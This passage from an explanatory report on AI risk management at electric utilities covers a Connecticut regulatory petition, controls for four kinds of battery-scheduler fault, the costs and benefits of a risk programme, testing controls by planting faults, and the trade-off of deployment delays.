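In neighbouring Connecticut, Attorney General William Tong and Consumer Counsel Claire Coleman have petitioned the state's utility regulator to open a similar inquiry, as WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026) reported on 13 October. They want details of each AI system, the level of human oversight, the protocols that govern its use and the outside suppliers involved. Tong said that his office knows the utilities use AI but that the extent is not public. The petition creates no duty for the utilities unless the regulator acts on it.

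### Four battery faults in one programme

A risk management programme has a control for each of the four faults that made the battery sell at the wrong time. Each control should catch its fault, and it leaves evidence that someone else can check.

| Fault | Control that should catch it | Evidence it leaves | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspecification: the penalty for lost supply is $1,000 per MWh instead of $10,000 | Control-room staff review the objective before release | A dated specification with both values and the reviewers' objection | The owner blocks release until designers correct the penalty |
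| Learned-model error: the model estimates a 1% risk instead of 5% | Testers score high-risk hours separately, then compare forecasts with outcomes in use | Test results and a log of forecasts and emergencies | The owner limits the model's use while developers retrain it |
| Implementation fault: the price feed shows a difference of $2,500 instead of $250 | Engineers compare the feed with published prices after every change | A change record and the two sets of prices | The engineer responsible for the feed corrects it and repeats the test |
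| Malfunction: a frozen process repeats an old command | A watchdog raises an alarm when the scheduler stops updating | Time-stamped commands and the alarm log | The person on shift blocks new commands and starts the fallback |

The control for misspecification is the easiest to defeat. If the supplier set the value of lost load at $1,000 and the operator never wrote down its own value, reviewers have nothing to check the supplier's figure against. The operator should therefore set its value before looking at any product. Monitoring the battery's charge after release may still catch an error that reviewers miss.

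Detecting errors in a learned model requires long records. If a model forecasts a 1% risk on only 20 days a year, an operator needs five years to collect the 100 such days that would usually expose an error in the forecast. An operator that kept logs only for the six-month minimum in the EU's AI Act could delete the evidence before it had enough to recognise the error.

Evidence of a malfunction can disappear quickly. Restarting a frozen process may clear the memory that would have shown why it froze. The person on shift should still restore safe operation first, but the system can automatically copy its logs to another computer so that the restart doesn't erase them.

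The table also assumes that the battery's owner and the grid operator want the same thing. If a trading company owns the battery, it may consider the $1,000 penalty commercially sensible. The grid operator can't correct software it doesn't control, so it would have to set the reserve requirement in the contract or market rules, check the battery's charge independently, and have the right to suspend the battery from providing reserve.

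### Would the programme pay for itself?

Whether a risk management programme is worth its cost depends on how the utility uses AI. Suppose a programme costs $300,000 a year, including staff and testing, and each wrong sale loses $25,000 on average. The programme then has to prevent 12 wrong sales a year to pay for itself. That could be easy for a company with many automatic schedulers, since a single wrong penalty might cause 12 wrong sales in a few months. A rural cooperative that uses AI only to draft letters would waste its money on the same programme.

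A cooperative can match its risk management work to the consequences of a failure. It could keep a one-page inventory, name an owner and review the tool once a year. Cooperatives that buy the same product could share the cost of testing it, although each would still have to check its own data connections and settings.

AI projects often fail to pay for themselves even without these costs. Idaho National Laboratory's *Cognito Workbook 2026* (2026) reports that 95% of organisations see little or no measurable return on their AI investments. The laboratory attributes most of the failures to a poor match between business needs and organisations' capabilities, not to limits of the technology. Requiring an owner to state what a system is for could therefore save money, even though it adds to the project's cost, because the owner may discover that nobody needs the system before paying to install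 it. The figure is only a rough guide for utilities, because it covers many industries and the laboratory is presenting its own framework as a remedy.

### Can paperwork prevent an outage?

A system can be unsafe even when all its forms are complete. Duke's outage tool, for example, had a successful test on record when it failed. If managers reward staff for completed forms, which are only a proxy for safety, staff may learn to fill them in quickly without looking for faults.

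An operator can test its risk management programme by having someone outside the project plant faults in a copy of the system, such as a wrong penalty, an outdated line limit or a frozen data feed, and see whether the usual controls catch them. A few planted faults can't prove that the controls are reliable, but even one missed fault would show staff which control to repair, which they couldn't learn from a completed form.

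There is little direct evidence that such programmes reduce outages. Neither NIST's framework nor the Idaho white paper compares reliability at utilities that follow its advice with reliability at those that don't. The main argument for a programme is that its controls could have caught known failures, such as the untested interaction between Duke's programs. These failures are a good reason to adopt the controls, but they don't show how many outages the controls would prevent.

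### The cost of waiting

Reviews and trials also delay any benefits a system could bring. Stewart and colleagues argue that not using AI is risky too, because manual work may be too slow during a widespread emergency. In National Grid Partners' *2026 Utility Innovation Survey* (2026), 84% of organisations said they already need more than a year to take an innovation project from pilot to full use, up from 66% in 2024.

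The survey doesn't show that risk management causes the delay. Respondents blamed a shortage of workers with AI skills and the industry's cautious culture, among other reasons. The projects were also not limited to AI. National Grid Partners invests in AI companies, so it has an interest in faster adoption.

An operator can estimate whether a particular delay is worthwhile. Suppose a fault-location tool would shorten 200 outages a year by 15 minutes each, with 1,000 customers affected every time. It would save 50,000 customer-hours a year, so a six-month review costs 25,000. A serious error that cut off 100,000 customers for three hours would cost 300,000. The review is then worth its delay only if it lowers the chance of such an error by more than

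25,000 / 300,000 ≈ 8.3 percentage points

A tool that only suggests where a crew should look for a fault is unlikely to pose much risk, so a few weeks of testing alongside the existing method may be enough. If the same tool could open and close switches across a city, a six-month review would be much easier to justify. The operator could release the advisory version first and keep the switching function disabled until tests of that function are complete. Customers would then get most of the benefit during the longer review, and the operator could use crews' reports of where they found each fault as evidence when deciding whether to allow automatic switching.
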